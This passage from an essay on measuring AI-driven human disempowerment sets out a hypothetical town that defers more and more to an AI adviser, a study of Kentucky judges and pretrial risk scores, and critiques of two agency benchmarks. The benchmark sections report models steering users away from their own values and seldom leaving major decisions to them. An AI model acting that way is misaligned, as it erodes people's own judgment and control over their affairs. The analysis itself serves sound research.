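The amount of use may also be the wrong thing to compare. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults why they used AI, and a year later measured how disruptive and hard to control their use had become. People with stronger motives of any kind, from learning to escaping their problems, had more trouble later. What they used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it, and using it to manage their feelings was the main risk. Comparing heavy and light users would group a programmer who runs agents all day with someone who can't get through an argument with her husband without asking a chatbot.

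Finally, comparing light users of AI with heavy users would miss losses that they share. If a town dismisses its planning officer because most councillors are happy with the AI, a resident who has never used a chatbot loses the officer's help just as her neighbours do.

### One town, two futures

Suppose a town's officials and residents consult one AI adviser about planning, schools and benefits. At the start, it is right 70% of the time, and they adopt 40% of its recommendations without checking them. Five years later, it is right 90% of the time, and they adopt 70% without checking. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns show alternative futures for the same town.

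| | At the start | Benign future | Worrying future |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations adopted on the AI's word** | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| **Correct advice adopted** | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| **Wrong advice adopted** | 12% | 16% | 61% |
| **Cases judged correctly without AI** | 68% | 66% | 52% |
| **Suspected mistakes that people overrule** | 80% | 78% | 25% |
| **Average price for a month without it, alone** | $60 | $90 | $90 |
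| **Average price if the whole town stops** | $55 | $80 | −$20 |
| **Endorse the change after seeing the record** | – | 80% | 84% |
| **Said at the start that they would accept this future** | – | 74% | 31% |

A survey of how much people defer would give the same result in both futures, and a survey of how content they are would make the worrying one look slightly better. In the benign future, the gap between how often people adopt correct and wrong advice grows from 40 points to 60. Out of every 1,000 recommendations, they adopt 16 wrong ones, down from 36 at the start. In the worrying future, the gap shrinks to 10 points and they adopt 61 wrong ones, even though the AI makes a third as many mistakes as it did at the start. If an update made the AI as unreliable as it was then, they would adopt 183 wrong recommendations in the worrying future and 48 in the benign one.

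Real towns would probably have mixed results. If residents' own judgment fell to 52% but the town employed two good auditors who caught most of the mistakes and could get them reversed, the town would still control its affairs, but it would be vulnerable because nobody could replace those two people. The tests therefore have to cover institutions as well as individuals, and the number a town passes would be a poor summary.

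Researchers should publish in advance what would count as failure, such as the follow-rate gap falling by more than ten points. If deference rose as much as it does here but the towns with early access still looked like the benign column, premise 3 would be wrong about this kind of system, at least over five years.

### Kentucky's judges

In both futures, the town's deference rises and stays high. Judges in Kentucky followed a different pattern after a 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. The score predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The law made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it if they gave a reason.

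In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases to study a law that backed the use of risk-assessment recommendations in bail decisions. The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Over the following years, judges followed the recommendations less and drifted back towards their old habits, though they still received a recommendation in every case.

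This is good evidence that deference doesn't always keep rising. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted another tool for predicting reoffending, criticizes many researchers for assuming without evidence that officials rely on such tools uncritically. Kentucky's judges easily pass the test of whether people use their power to overrule a tool.

The case offers less evidence about whether the judges used that power well. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants rose after the law, so the judges may have been responding to bad results. They may equally have ignored good advice because they went back to old habits, which would depend no more on the adviser's reliability than blind obedience does.

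Kentucky's judges also differed from today's chatbot users in ways that made resistance easier. They had years of experience deciding without the score, whereas a judge who trained with it from the start would have no old habits to return to. The score was a simple points system that couldn't argue or answer questions. Judges could also expect public anger if they released someone dangerous, but few people would notice if they kept a defendant in jail unnecessarily. In the case of the councillor with the warehouse, the person who overruled the system took the blame. Experienced programmers, who chose their tool and found it useful, have moved towards more automatic approval. Whether deference rises or falls over time may depend largely on who gets blamed for mistakes and whether people wanted the adviser.

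### What existing indicators and benchmarks miss

Kulveit and colleagues' indicators, such as AI's share of GDP, measure how much AI does and would look the same in both of the town's futures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set alongside those indicators: distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds past which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring which remedies work. The five tests address the first priority but don't locate the thresholds, and researchers may learn where those are only from places that have crossed one.

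The best-known benchmark of whether AI models support human agency is *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025). It tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI model scored the replies. In one kind of test, the user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer.

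Overall support for agency was low to moderate, and no developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, at 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In those tests, users had odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, and models were scored on whether they respected those values or steered the user towards money and other conventional benefits. Scores could also fall sharply between generations. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

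Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that every test is a single message in English, and they warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency or as a target. Some of the behaviours are also debatable. For example, an expert who knows what she left out of her question may not want the model to ask about it.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) deals with the single-message problem by simulating six-turn conversations. It used an AI judge to score ten leading models on 809 measures of how AI affects people's minds, health and relationships. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

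The users in both benchmarks are simulated, so they can't lose a skill, get used to being helped or stop caring who decides. The benchmarks measure how assistants behave, but the argument about disempowerment concerns what happens to people. An assistant with a perfect score could still leave its users unable to judge anything without it if they ignore its questions and wait for the answer, while one with a bad score could do no harm if its users are experts who check everything.

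Benchmarks are much cheaper than five-year studies, though, and developers can run them before releasing a model. They would be far more useful if somebody checked them against human outcomes. Researchers could randomly assign people in a panel study to an assistant that scores well on HumanAgencyBench or one that scores badly, then compare how the two groups do on the five tests a year later. If the groups did equally well, developers would have little reason to think raising the score protects anyone.
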